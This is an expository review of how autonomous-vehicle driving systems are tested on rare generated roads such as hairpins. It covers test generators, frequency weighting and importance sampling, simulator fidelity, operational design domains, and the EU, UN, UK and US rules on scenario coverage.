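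*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) presents a test generator designed to produce rare but valid inputs. Its autoencoder's compressed codes follow a standard normal distribution, so codes farther from the centre are less probable. The tool draws ordinary tests from the region that holds 99% of the probability, and rare ones from a thin outer shell between the regions that hold 99.99% and 99.9999%. It divides each number in the code into 20 intervals and chooses codes so that, for any three of the numbers, every possible combination of intervals appears at least once. The decoder then turns each code into an image, and the tool counts a fault when two networks trained on the same data give different outputs for it.

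For handwritten digits, the tool found 768 faults in the ordinary region and 3,145 in the rare shell, with only 9% more tests. The number of faults rose by between 14% and 51% for clothing, photographed digits and views of an airport runway. It did not rise for images from a driving simulator, where the tool found 1,567 faults in the ordinary region and 1,559 in the rare shell, from about 26,000 tests in each.

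Part of the reason may be how the study counted driving faults. The tool counted a fault only when two steering networks turned in opposite directions and by sufficiently different amounts. If both steered too little on a sharp bend, it recorded nothing. The autoencoder also performed worst on driving images, where its output came close to only 27% of the real test images, compared with at least 57% for the other datasets. Searching for rare inputs inside the distribution is sensible, but this experiment gives little evidence that it already works for driving.

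The boundary between rare and invalid inputs is also unclear. Dola and colleagues expect that going too far from the centre will produce inputs unlike the training data, and they leave finding the limit to future work. Closeness to the data may be better understood as an adjustable setting. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) studies a method that pulls codes towards their average, which makes the images more realistic but less diverse. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) shares the concern about unrealistic tests but criticises CIT4DNN for targeting rarity instead of the network's weaknesses, since a rare input may not expose any.

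### Which distribution?

Dola's argument depends on the phrase "the data distribution that the training examples represent", which could mean either the roads the system is for or the roads the engineers happened to sample. The claim that a builder promised nothing outside the distribution is plausible only on the first meaning, but the check measures the second. Dola says in the 2021 study that a low score implies the network had too few training samples near the test input. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reports that other, more recent studies define invalid inputs as those under-represented in the training set.

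Even when the engineers do nothing wrong, the training data can lack a road that the system is meant to handle. Suppose that one trip in ten thousand in a district includes a hairpin and that the engineers record 1,000 trips chosen at random. The chance that none of them includes a hairpin is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A check that works as intended will therefore probably reject the hairpin, even though the system is meant to handle it. A builder who records only the valley roads will never record a hairpin. The check also gives builders a reason to collect less data, because more failures then count as out-of-distribution.

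Writers who favor staying close to the training data don't always use "in-distribution" in the same sense. Dola and colleagues count DeepJanus as a generator of in-distribution tests because it changes features such as the shape of a road rather than pixels. But one of the cars tested with DeepJanus had been trained on a single wavy road, so most of the roads it was tested on were unlike anything in its training. "In-distribution" here seems to mean that the input looks like a road, which is close to the first view's requirement.

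Measuring the road itself would at least make the comparison explicit. *DreamTest* (2026) does this for a small simulated car, treating the 20% of roads with the greatest summed curvature as out-of-distribution. Rather than discard these roads, it runs the car on them to test whether a program that predicts failures still works away from its training data. However, if curvature is summed over evenly spaced points, a 30 m hairpin and a sweeping 300 m half-circle score about the same, because halving the radius of a half-circle doubles the curvature at each point but also halves the number of points. A tester worried about hairpins should use the tightest radius instead.

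Dola also proposes a design that would make the second view much easier to defend. The car would run the familiarity check itself and send an image to the steering network only if it passed the check. Otherwise, the car would return an error. Tests of the steering network could then stay close to the training data, but tests of the check would have to cover a much wider range of images. The hairpin would be a fair test of whether the check detects an unfamiliar road.

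SelfOracle shows that this is partly feasible. In 72 simulations, it predicted 77% of crashes and road departures, up to six seconds in advance. At 30 mph, the top speed in those runs, a car travels about 80 m in six seconds, which leaves room to stop. But the unfamiliar conditions were darkness, rain, snow and fog, all of which change the whole image. A dry hairpin in daylight changes much less of the image, and Stocco and Calzana didn't test whether SelfOracle would detect a change in the road's shape.

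## The case for weighting roads by how often they occur

A road may be missing from the training data because the engineers overlooked it or because hardly anyone drives on it, and people who weight failures by frequency see these as very different cases. They accept that the hairpin is a valid test and that a car leaving its lane there has failed. But a safety team that spends a month on hairpins has a month less for the bends and junctions its customers use every day, so it needs to know how often the failure will happen on real journeys.

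*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) takes this argument from older research on software. In directed testing, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to expose faults. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile, so each kind of situation appears as often as it does in use. Most road generators are used for directed testing, while driving many miles on public roads is close to operational testing.

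Counting the bugs fixed can favor very different work from counting the failures prevented. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's 1980 study of large IBM software systems, where over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. A bug that causes a failure every five years produces as many failures as a thousand of these, so fixing it would help users more than fixing 900 of the rare bugs. But if a million cars ran continuously, each 5,000-year bug would still cause about 200 failures a year.

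### How much risk the hairpin adds

Zhao and colleagues measure risk by the probability of failure per scenario, θ. A scenario is a short piece of driving, including its road, weather and traffic, and θ is the chance that the system fails on one drawn at random from the operational profile:

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is a scenario, I(x) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is its probability density in actual use. If a tester sorts the scenarios into n types, this becomes a weighted sum:

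θ = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ

where θᵢ is the failure rate on type i and Opᵢ is that type's share of all scenarios.

Suppose the car fails on one hairpin in ten, but only once in a million scenarios on other roads. The risk from hairpins then depends on how common they are:

| Share of scenarios with a hairpin | Failures on hairpins, per million scenarios | Failures on other roads, per million scenarios |
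|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | about 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | about 1 |

Suppose the car and its fault stay the same and only the frequency of hairpins changes. If hairpins make up 0.1% of scenarios, they cause about 100 times as many failures as all other roads together. At about one in 100,000, they cause as many failures as all other roads. At one in ten million, they add about 1%, and even a perfect repair would barely change the accident figures.

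The answer also depends on the unit. In a district where one trip in ten thousand includes a hairpin, hairpins make up one scenario in 100,000 if a trip has ten scenarios, but one in a million if it has a hundred. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether to count by scenario, trip or mission. They also let "failure" mean anything from a near miss to a death, so a team that cares about harm has to weight failures by severity as well as frequency.

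### When it pays to look for rare roads

It might seem to follow that testers should simply drive on ordinary roads in their natural proportions. Zhao and colleagues show that it doesn't, using an older model of a system with a single fault that causes a failure with probability q per scenario in normal use. The tester runs t tests, and if any of them fails, the engineers remove the fault completely. After mile-based testing, which samples scenarios as they naturally occur, the expected probability of failure is

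q(1 − q)ᵗ

After scenario-based testing, where the tester decides how many tests each type of scenario gets, it is

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

where tᵢ is the number of tests of type i and dᵢ is the chance that one of them exposes the fault.

Sampling roads by how often they occur can catch faults on common roads that an equal division of tests would probably miss. Suppose 1,000 tests cover 20 types of road, motorways make up 60% of scenarios, and a car has a fault that one motorway test in 200 exposes. Natural sampling misses the fault about 5% of the time. Dividing the tests equally misses it 78% of the time, because only 50 tests are on motorways. Equal division does better when the fault is on a rare road. If the car instead fails on a tenth of hairpins, and hairpins make up one scenario in 1,000, equal division misses the fault about 0.5% of the time, while natural sampling includes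 about one hairpin and misses the fault about 90% of the time.

So neither method is always better. When the tester divides the tests equally among n types, scenario-based testing does better if the faulty type's share of real driving is well below 1/n, and worse if it is well above. This simple model assumes one fault, a perfect repair, and a list of types that already includes hairpins. It still shows that a rare road can be a good place to look for faults, even though its frequency limits how much repairing a fault there can help.

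### Testing rare roads often and correcting for it

Importance sampling lets a tester drive plenty of hairpins and still estimate the real risk. The generator produces rare roads far more often than they occur, and the tester then multiplies each result by the road's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test:

estimate of θ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where n is now the number of tests, P is a scenario's probability in real driving and Q is its probability in the test.

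Suppose hairpins are one scenario in 100,000 in real driving, and the tester makes them half of 1,000 tests. The car fails on 50 of the 500 hairpins, a raw failure rate of 5% for the whole set. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. Adding the 50 weights and dividing by 1,000 gives one failure per million scenarios, which is the hairpins' contribution to the failure rate in real driving. Natural sampling would need about 50 million scenarios to produce as many hairpin failures.

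The 500 ordinary roads in the test will almost certainly produce no failures, so the estimate will reflect only failures on the hairpins. A single failure on an ordinary road would have a weight of about 2 and add 0.002 to the estimate, 2,000 times the hairpins' whole contribution. A good test therefore has to make failures more common on ordinary roads too, for instance by adding difficult traffic.

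The method needs an accurate estimate of P, how common the road really is. A tester who thinks hairpins are ten times as common as they are will overstate their risk tenfold. The method also fails for roads that the generator never produces. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states formally that Q must be above zero wherever a failure can happen in real use. The road-generation contests allowed no junctions, so no weighting of their results can show how a system handles roundabouts.

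Search programs such as DeepJanus choose new roads according to how the car did on earlier ones, so they have no known probability of producing a particular hairpin. Zhao and colleagues note that testers sometimes approximate Q. Without at least an approximation, testers can't turn a count of failures into an estimate of risk.

### Crash rates from simulated traffic

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) applied importance sampling to motorway traffic in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They used recordings of human driving, including a dataset covering 34.9 million miles, to work out how often drivers brake, accelerate or change lanes in a given situation. In their simulation, the surrounding cars mostly follow these frequencies. At dangerous moments, the program makes one car more likely to do something that could cause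 a crash, such as cutting in. It records how much it changed the probability and corrects for this later. It altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the car under test.

The method was tested on two automated drivers, one based on standard traffic models and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes. Each test covered 400 m. Reaching a set level of precision took 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million for the model-based driver, about 500 times fewer, and 23,200 instead of 141 million for the trained driver, about 6,000 times fewer.

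The trained driver had 0.046 accidents per test in the altered traffic, or roughly one every five and a half miles. After weighting, the estimate was one accident per 1.54 million miles, so the raw count overstated the risk by a factor of nearly 300,000. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) had already ranked dangerous scenarios by their probability in normal traffic, which helps engineers decide what to fix first.

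Feng and colleagues weighted the behaviour of other vehicles, using data from dry motorways in daylight, and didn't vary how often each road layout appeared. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the approach to town driving. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, on a route with signalised junctions and roundabouts. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

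In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The rates are close partly because the researchers adjusted the frequency of simulated human errors to fit real crash data. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so its crash rate leaves out errors in detecting them. Every lap follows the same route, so the rate applies to that mix of roads, not to a town with fewer roundabouts.

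The test still found a fault that depended on the road layout. On a small roundabout, when another car edged in at a particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That supports spending most effort on ordinary driving. But most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so the figure doesn't show that the cars handle unusual roads well.

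### Checking simulated risk against real risk

Importance sampling corrects for how often situations occur, but not for a simulated car that behaves differently from a real one. Zhao and colleagues propose a check called Risk Estimation Fidelity. A simulator passes if

Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where θ̂ₛ and θ̂ᵣ are the failure probabilities estimated from simulated and real driving, ε is the largest acceptable difference and α is the accepted chance of exceeding it.

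In one example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on real roads (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the estimates are within two percentage points of each other. The calculation gives only 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the confidence to only 91%, because extra data reduce random error but not any bias in the simulator. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and just passes.

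They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and, after allowing for the tolerance of two percentage points, conclude with 90% confidence that the real rate is between 0.7% and 5.0%. The same calculation on the 500 real scenarios alone gives about 2.1% to 4.7%. The simulation makes the estimate less precise because the tolerance is more than half the rate being estimated. Zhao and colleagues say a tighter tolerance would make the result more useful. For a car that fails once in a million scenarios, the tolerance would have to be thousands of times smaller, and reaching it would take a great deal of real driving.

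The check also compares only totals. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, real and simulated estimates can agree even when the failures behind them are very different. A simulator that produced too many failures on hairpins and too few at junctions could pass.

### Failure counts that can't become risk estimates

Many published test methods don't provide what these calculations need. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) concludes that for many methods, nobody can accurately estimate validity, meaning how well the results reflect what the method claims to measure. One example is the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems. It adds up failures from easy tests, hard tests and tests outside normal conditions, with no explanation of how the number of tests of each kind relates to how often such situations occur on real roads.

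Duplicates and unavoidable crashes distort the totals further. Li and colleagues report that the tool DoppelTest produced 52 accident scenarios, only 4 of them distinct. In a manual review of 192 accidents generated by another tool, AV-Fuzzer, the surrounding vehicles were to blame for 151. Li and colleagues want tests to stay within the conditions a system is designed for, which is close to using the operational design domain to choose tests.

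Li and colleagues' critique also applies to counting miles. They describe a car that joins a main road without slowing down for traffic. If it and an approaching car travel at the same speed, they collide only when their distances from the merge point differ by no more than 10 m. At most merges the careless car gets through by luck, which Li and colleagues call a false acceptance. Someone estimating risk would disagree, because if most real merges are empty, the careless car will rarely crash, and the estimate should reflect that. The pass is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the car can merge safely, or if traffic later gets heavier.

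### Uncertain frequencies

Opponents of weighting reply that nobody knows how common rare layouts are. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, accept this and estimate a range for each frequency instead of a single number. They combine a prior expectation with observed data:

expected share = (n₀y + c)/(n₀ + n)

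where y is the share the analyst expected beforehand, n₀ is how many observations that expectation is worth, and c is how often the situation came up in n observations. They use a range of values for n₀, such as 5 to 20, because analysts can rarely justify a single one.

If an analyst expected one hairpin per 1,000 scenarios and then saw none in 1,000, the formula gives between 5 and 20 hairpins per million scenarios. At 10 per million, hairpins cause as many failures as all other roads combined, so these data don't show which is the greater risk. A rough estimate is often enough, though. If hairpins occur in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 scenarios, they cause at least ten times as many failures as everything else, and the team should fix those failures. Roads are also easier to count than sudden lane changes. An analyst can find tight bends on a map and combine them with traffic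 counts, although Zhao and colleagues point out that new roads and roadworks keep changing the profile.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the ranges to judge whether a set of tests is representative. Their main measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each situation's share of the tests and its share of real driving. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Their example has 1,600 scenarios in 32 categories and gives a distance between 0.0011 and 0.0045, which they call highly representative. However, the example seems to use the tests' own counts as the observations of real driving, which would explain much of the match. A set of tests can also have a small distance and still miss many failures. If hairpins are one scenario in 100,000 but account for half of the failures, a set without any hairpins could have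 a distance of only 0.00001 and miss all of those failures.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes comparing systems by how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for each one, without using how often those scenarios occur. It argues that for highly automated vehicles this gives approximately the same comparison as crash rates. That can't hold for every pair of systems. Suppose a rival to our car fails on only one hairpin in 100, but fails ten times as often as our car on ordinary roads. If hairpins take up much of the space of possible roads but are only one in ten million of the scenarios that cars actually meet, the rival looks safer even though it fails about ten times as often in actual use.

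### People who live on the rare road

A fleet average can also hide the risk to people who use a rare road every day. Suppose hairpins are one scenario in ten million for the fleet, but one in 20 for a family living above a hairpin. The fleet fails about once in a million scenarios, and the family's car fails about once in 200, roughly 5,000 times as often. An engineer who looked only at the average would give fixing the hairpin failures a low priority.

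Weighting by frequency can handle this if the engineer uses the family's own profile. Only the shares in the formula for θ change. But the engineer needs records that show where the failures happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that coarse records can produce dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. In their study, the missing detail is whether a failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, not which road it happened on. But they limit each assessment to an "operational slice", such as dry daytime city driving within a certain speed range, and a team could treat mountain roads as a slice too.

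Safe driving elsewhere can only partly replace safe driving on the road in question. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how far a good record in one setting supports a claim about another. In their example, the car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even then, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer. The family's engineer has no reason to think the mountain road is as safe as the fleet's usual roads, so the fleet's record should count for even less.

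Another answer is to set a minimum standard for each situation alongside the average. Liu and colleagues pair their crash-rate estimate with a test of 14 driving skills. The car passes a skill only if it avoids a collision in every case, so safe driving elsewhere can't offset a failure. They choose cases that cover different levels of difficulty and don't weight the result by how often each case occurs. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. When other vehicles merged into a roundabout ahead of it, it collided in 46% of cases.

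Such a standard protects the family only if the list includes hairpins, and frequency can influence that choice too. Liu and colleagues selected skills that cover the crash types responsible for 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county. A list based on county crash totals could easily leave out a hairpin that only one village uses.

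## The case for letting the declared operating conditions decide

A notice in a lift gives the maximum load, and passengers rely on it without asking which loads the engineers tested. People who hold the fourth view want to treat driving systems the same way. The maker declares an operational design domain, and customers, insurers and other road users rely on it without seeing the training data. If the domain includes 30 m hairpins, the car must be able to drive them. A maker whose training roads had no bend that tight has to collect more data or declare a smaller domain.

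The declaration also protects the maker. If every road that people can recognise were a fair test, a system sold only for motorways could fail by leaving its lane on a mountain pass. On the fourth view, that result counts against the system only if it should not have operated there at all. The operational profile doesn't determine whether a test is fair either, so a hairpin that serves one village is as fair a test as a busy junction if both are in the domain.

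Both sides can also agree on whether a test is fair before anyone runs it, by measuring the hairpin's radius and checking it against the declared operating conditions. To decide whether the hairpin is close enough to the training data, they would need a familiarity check, and the checks that Dola and Zhang compared sometimes disagreed completely about the same images.

How much a maker promises depends on the product. UN Regulation 171 distinguishes driver assistance from automated driving. An automated system handles every situation reasonably expected in its domain without the driver's help, while an assistance system leaves the driver responsible throughout. A lane-keeping component sold as assistance can therefore leave the hairpin to the driver. But a system with an unlimited domain is meant to drive everywhere. Any road a person could drive is inside that domain, so the fourth view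 gives the same answer as the first.

### Writing a road into the domain

These declarations usually take their vocabulary from ISO 34503, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published to help makers, regulators and buyers describe a domain in the same terms. The standard grew out of *PAS 1883:2020* (BSI, 2020), a specification from the British national standards body. BSI has since withdrawn that specification and replaced it with *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025), a guide to applying the international standard.

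ISO 34503 divides a domain into scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements such as traffic. Roads belong to the scenery. The standard has separate headings for a road's type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface, and it divides junctions into roundabouts and intersections. Geometry includes whether the road is straight or curved and whether it slopes. A domain's definition can include a feature, exclude it or allow it on a condition. The draft that ISO (2022) circulated for comment includes an example of a car that may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

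A maker could treat bends in the same way. Here are two possible entries for the same car:

| Attribute | Valley domain | Mountain domain |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Two-lane rural roads | Two-lane rural roads |
| Bends | Radius of 50 m or more | Radius of 25 m or more |
| Top speed | 70 km/h, or 40 km/h on bends under 150 m | The same, but 25 km/h on bends under 50 m |
| Junctions | T-junctions and crossroads, no roundabouts | T-junctions and crossroads, no roundabouts |

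The 30 m hairpin is outside the valley domain and inside the mountain domain. An entry that only excluded "sharp bends" would not settle whether the hairpin was in the domain, and it would not meet the draft's requirement for an objective measurement of every attribute. The maker should also state where to measure the radius, because a hairpin's inner lane has a radius a few metres smaller than its outer lane's.

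### Driving the hairpin or stopping before it

A car whose declared operating conditions include mountain roads passes if it drives a hairpin safely. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes a lane-keeping test of this kind, in which the vehicle must stay in its lane "across the speed range and different curvatures within its system boundaries".

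A complete driving system also has to choose its speed, so entering a bend too fast is the system's error rather than a fault in the test. Under the regulation, a shuttle with standing passengers should normally keep its combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² or less where no specific traffic rule applies. At a steady speed, this allows about 53 km/h on a 90 m bend but only about 31 km/h on the hairpin, so a shuttle that entered the hairpin at 50 km/h would have chosen the wrong speed before it began to steer.

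In the valley domain, the car must instead stop before the hairpin. The European Commission requires an automated system to recognise the boundaries of its domain, anticipate when it is about to leave, and perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre" when it reaches the boundary, slowing to a stop in the safest place available with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². From 70 km/h that takes about 47 m, and a second's delay in recognising the bend adds another 19 m. The car therefore needs information about the hairpin at least 66 m in advance. A camera might provide it across an open field, but on a wooded hillside the car would probably need a map.

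The tester then has to decide how much of the generated road to include in the car's map, since the road isn't on any real map. A car with no map of the road faces a harder test than one with the complete layout. Both tests are useful because real maps can be out of date, but their results mean different things.

The usual lane-keeping scores give the wrong result outside the domain. A valley car that drove the hairpin perfectly would score highly for its margin from the lane edge, although it had broken the rule by continuing. A car that stopped safely before the bend would fail the road-generation contests' requirement to reach the end of the road. Testers need a second score, based on whether the car recognised the boundary and how safely it stopped. A steering network like DAVE-2 can't do this alone, so another part of the system has to recognise the bend, as in Dola's proposal for a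 familiarity check inside the car.

ISO expects tests of both kinds. It wants developers to sort scenarios by whether they fall inside the domain, outside it or at its boundary. It considers tests outside the domain important for making sure that nobody can misuse the system there. One example in the 2022 draft is a system that does not switch on when someone tries to activate it outside its domain. A tester could run the valley car through bends of 55, 50 and 45 m to see whether it changes its behaviour in the right place.

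The hairpin is a fair test for both cars, but it tests steering and speed in the car whose domain includes it, and recognition and stopping in the other. This is the most attractive part of the fourth view, because the maker can't avoid being tested on a rare road by excluding it from the domain. But the two tests need different variations of the road. A tester checking steering and speed wants many kinds of hairpin, because each may cause a different steering error. When the car only has to recognise the hairpin and stop, the most useful variations are those that make the bend harder to see coming.

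### What official rules require

ISO 21448, the full standard that followed the ISO/PAS 21448 document mentioned earlier, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a bend. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the hardest to deal with because nobody can list them in advance, so the developer has to search for them until there is good reason to think the remaining risk is acceptably low. A road generator is one way to search, and each new hairpin on which the car fails becomes a known hazard that engineers can fix or exclude from the domain. The standard doesn't set a frequency below which developers may ignore a hazard.

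Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, in *Synthetic vs. Real*, read the standard as requiring tests of all relevant scenarios, especially in conditions that challenge the sensors and the system. They also found no established definition or measure of realism for artificial scenarios, so a maker who wants to dismiss a generated road as unrealistic has no agreed measure to cite.

UN Regulation 157 sets the best-known standard for judging a crash. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive on motorways and similar roads without the driver's constant attention. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The guidance on what is preventable uses a model of a competent and careful human driver, including how quickly that driver notices a car cutting in and how hard they brake. If the model driver would avoid the crash, the system should too.

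This guidance covers the behaviour of other vehicles, but the same reasoning works for unusual road layouts such as hairpins. A crash on a hairpin is foreseeable if the domain includes such bends. It is preventable if a careful driver would have slowed down and kept to the lane, which is nearly always true of a drivable bend in daylight on a dry road. A car cutting in may leave no time to react, but a driver who can't see round a hairpin can slow down before reaching it.

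#### The European Union

The European Commission's regulation comes closest to accepting generated roads. Scenarios that aren't on its list "shall be generated to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations", and makers can derive them from data or expert knowledge. It suggests combining unusual values of several features, including those of the road. The values should be reasonably foreseeable but "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases", which counts against the view that a test should stay close to recorded driving.

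The authority that approves the vehicle chooses combinations of test settings, including lane curvature, that must provide "sufficient test coverage". The maker must also show that the vehicle safely handles untested conditions that could occur in the domain. The minimum list of road layouts includes T-junctions, crossroads and roundabouts, as far as the domain includes them. Hairpins are not on the list, but the authority may add scenarios from the domain.

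A failure in simulation can't decide the approval by itself. Makers may use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage physically, but they have to show that the simulator is credible. The authority must still carry out or witness physical tests. Physical testing is fairly easy for the hairpin, because engineers can paint a 30 m bend on a test track. The regulation doesn't mention computer-generated road layouts or state how closely a generated scenario must resemble a real one.

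*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026), the latest amendment, adds detailed rules for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Such a car must plan a path that suits the parking area, including any "tight curve radii", and one test places an obstacle behind a curve. The amendment does not change the general rules on boundaries and road layouts.

#### The United Nations

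In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One part of the package, UN Regulation 185, would apply in countries that approve vehicles before sale, but it isn't yet in force as of early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

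Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's main paragraphs on testing. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in making the requirements sound demanding, but the quoted wording is fairly clear. A maker must explain how its scenarios provide "reasonable coverage of the ODD [operational design domain] and its boundaries" and what "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide this. It can find scenarios through data, expert knowledge or random methods, so a road generator seems to qualify. The quoted paragraphs don't mention generated road layouts or set a numerical target for coverage.

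The missing number reflects a choice about how to regulate. The meeting reports collected in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the maker's safety management, monitoring after release and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Draft guidance from the European Commission continues in this direction. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) lists four things that assessors can use to judge coverage: the operating environment, the driving skills shown, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. A footnote adds that none of them is enough alone. In a companion proposal, the Commission encourages makers to justify the number of scenarios they chose, but removes references to statistical methods for working out a sample size.

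#### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human benchmark. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average crash rate, which includes crashes caused by drunk and distracted drivers. The Act leaves the detail to those principles and to later regulations, and contains no rule on scenario coverage or generated roads. In 2025 the government said it planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

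American makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of seeking approval before sale. In January 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, asked for comments on the draft of a parallel UN text written for countries with such systems. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that has joined the agreement is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of such a text, but can give notice that it won't. The notice lists a safety case and a testing environment among the draft's requirements, but contains nothing on how scenarios should represent a domain. NHTSA (2026) is also seeking comments, due by July 2027, on possible guidance that might include chapters on driving skills and advanced test methods. For now, there is no federal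 rule on scenario coverage for an American maker to consult when its car fails on a generated hairpin.

### Makers who draw the domain narrowly

One objection is that this lets manufacturers choose what their systems are tested on. The European Commission and ISO's draft both leave the boundaries of the operating domain to the manufacturer. A manufacturer whose car fails on hairpins could raise the declared minimum curve radius to 50 m to exclude them.

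Excluding hairpins from the declared operating conditions is sometimes the right response. It is better to tell buyers that the car can't drive hairpins than to promise that it can, and under ISO's draft, developers are expected to enlarge or shrink the domain as they learn more. But the car then has to recognise hairpins and stop before them. The 2022 draft requires makers to define attributes so that the system can tell whether it is still inside the domain. A maker therefore can't exclude "roads on which the steering network makes a mistake", since the car has no way to recognise them in advance. It also can't exclude hairpins if the car detects them too late to stop.

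Frequent stops also cause trouble. The EU regulation requires tests to confirm that the vehicle doesn't disrupt traffic, for example by blocking the lane with too many emergency stops. A valley car sold in a mountain district would do this every day. ISO deals with the mismatch by separating the operational design domain from the "target operational domain", the conditions where the car will work. If the target domain includes hairpins and the design domain doesn't, the maker needs extra safety measures. A city council that buys a shuttle service can also write its own description of the roads and compare it with what the maker offers.

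Makers can limit a domain by place as well as by road features, which weakens the case for generated roads. Two of the three uses covered by the EU regulation are driving in a predefined area and driving on a fixed route. If a shuttle serves only a dozen streets, a generated hairpin is outside its domain, even if the radius and lane width fit the declaration. Testers would do better to copy those streets and vary what could change. For instance, roadworks can turn a straight street into a tight S-bend marked by cones, and the regulation includes roadworks in its tests where they are relevant to the domain.

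ISO's main defence against vague declarations is that declaring a general attribute puts all its predefined sub-attributes inside the domain, even if the declaration doesn't mention them. In the 2022 draft's example, if a car can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, its declaration must state that limit. Likewise, a maker who declares "curves" with no minimum radius has included hairpins. Makers have a good incentive to be precise, because a vague declaration works against them.

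This works only where makers have to use the standard. The EU's list of conditions that a system must recognise includes rain, time of day, lane markings and road category, but not the radius of a bend. The list isn't exhaustive, and curvature appears elsewhere in the test rules, but an assessor who relied on the list could miss that a domain didn't specify whether it covered hairpins. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the first version of the UN rules left out a common vocabulary for describing domains. Two makers could therefore both declare "rural roads" and mean different things.

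### How rare a foreseeable road can be

A European Commission regulation requires a driving system to handle all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios in its domain. It defines critical scenarios to include unexpected conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". A road can therefore be very rare and still foreseeable, but the regulation doesn't set a frequency below which a road is no longer foreseeable.

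Supporters have a good argument when only a single feature of the road is in question. A maker who declares that its system can handle bends with a radius of 25 m or more has foreseen a 30 m bend, however rare such bends are.

The answer is weaker for combinations of conditions. Five consecutive hairpins may each fit the mountain domain, and so may a hairpin just beyond a crest on wet asphalt with faded markings and a low sun ahead. The European Commission wants criteria that apply to all safety-relevant combinations that "may occur" in the domain, but a domain with ten attributes and five values for each has nearly ten million combinations. At a minute each, running them all on one simulator would take more than 18 years. A tester could cover every combination of three values in a few hundred tests, much as Dola's CIT4DNN tool does with its compressed codes, but would miss some failures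 that need four or five conditions at once.

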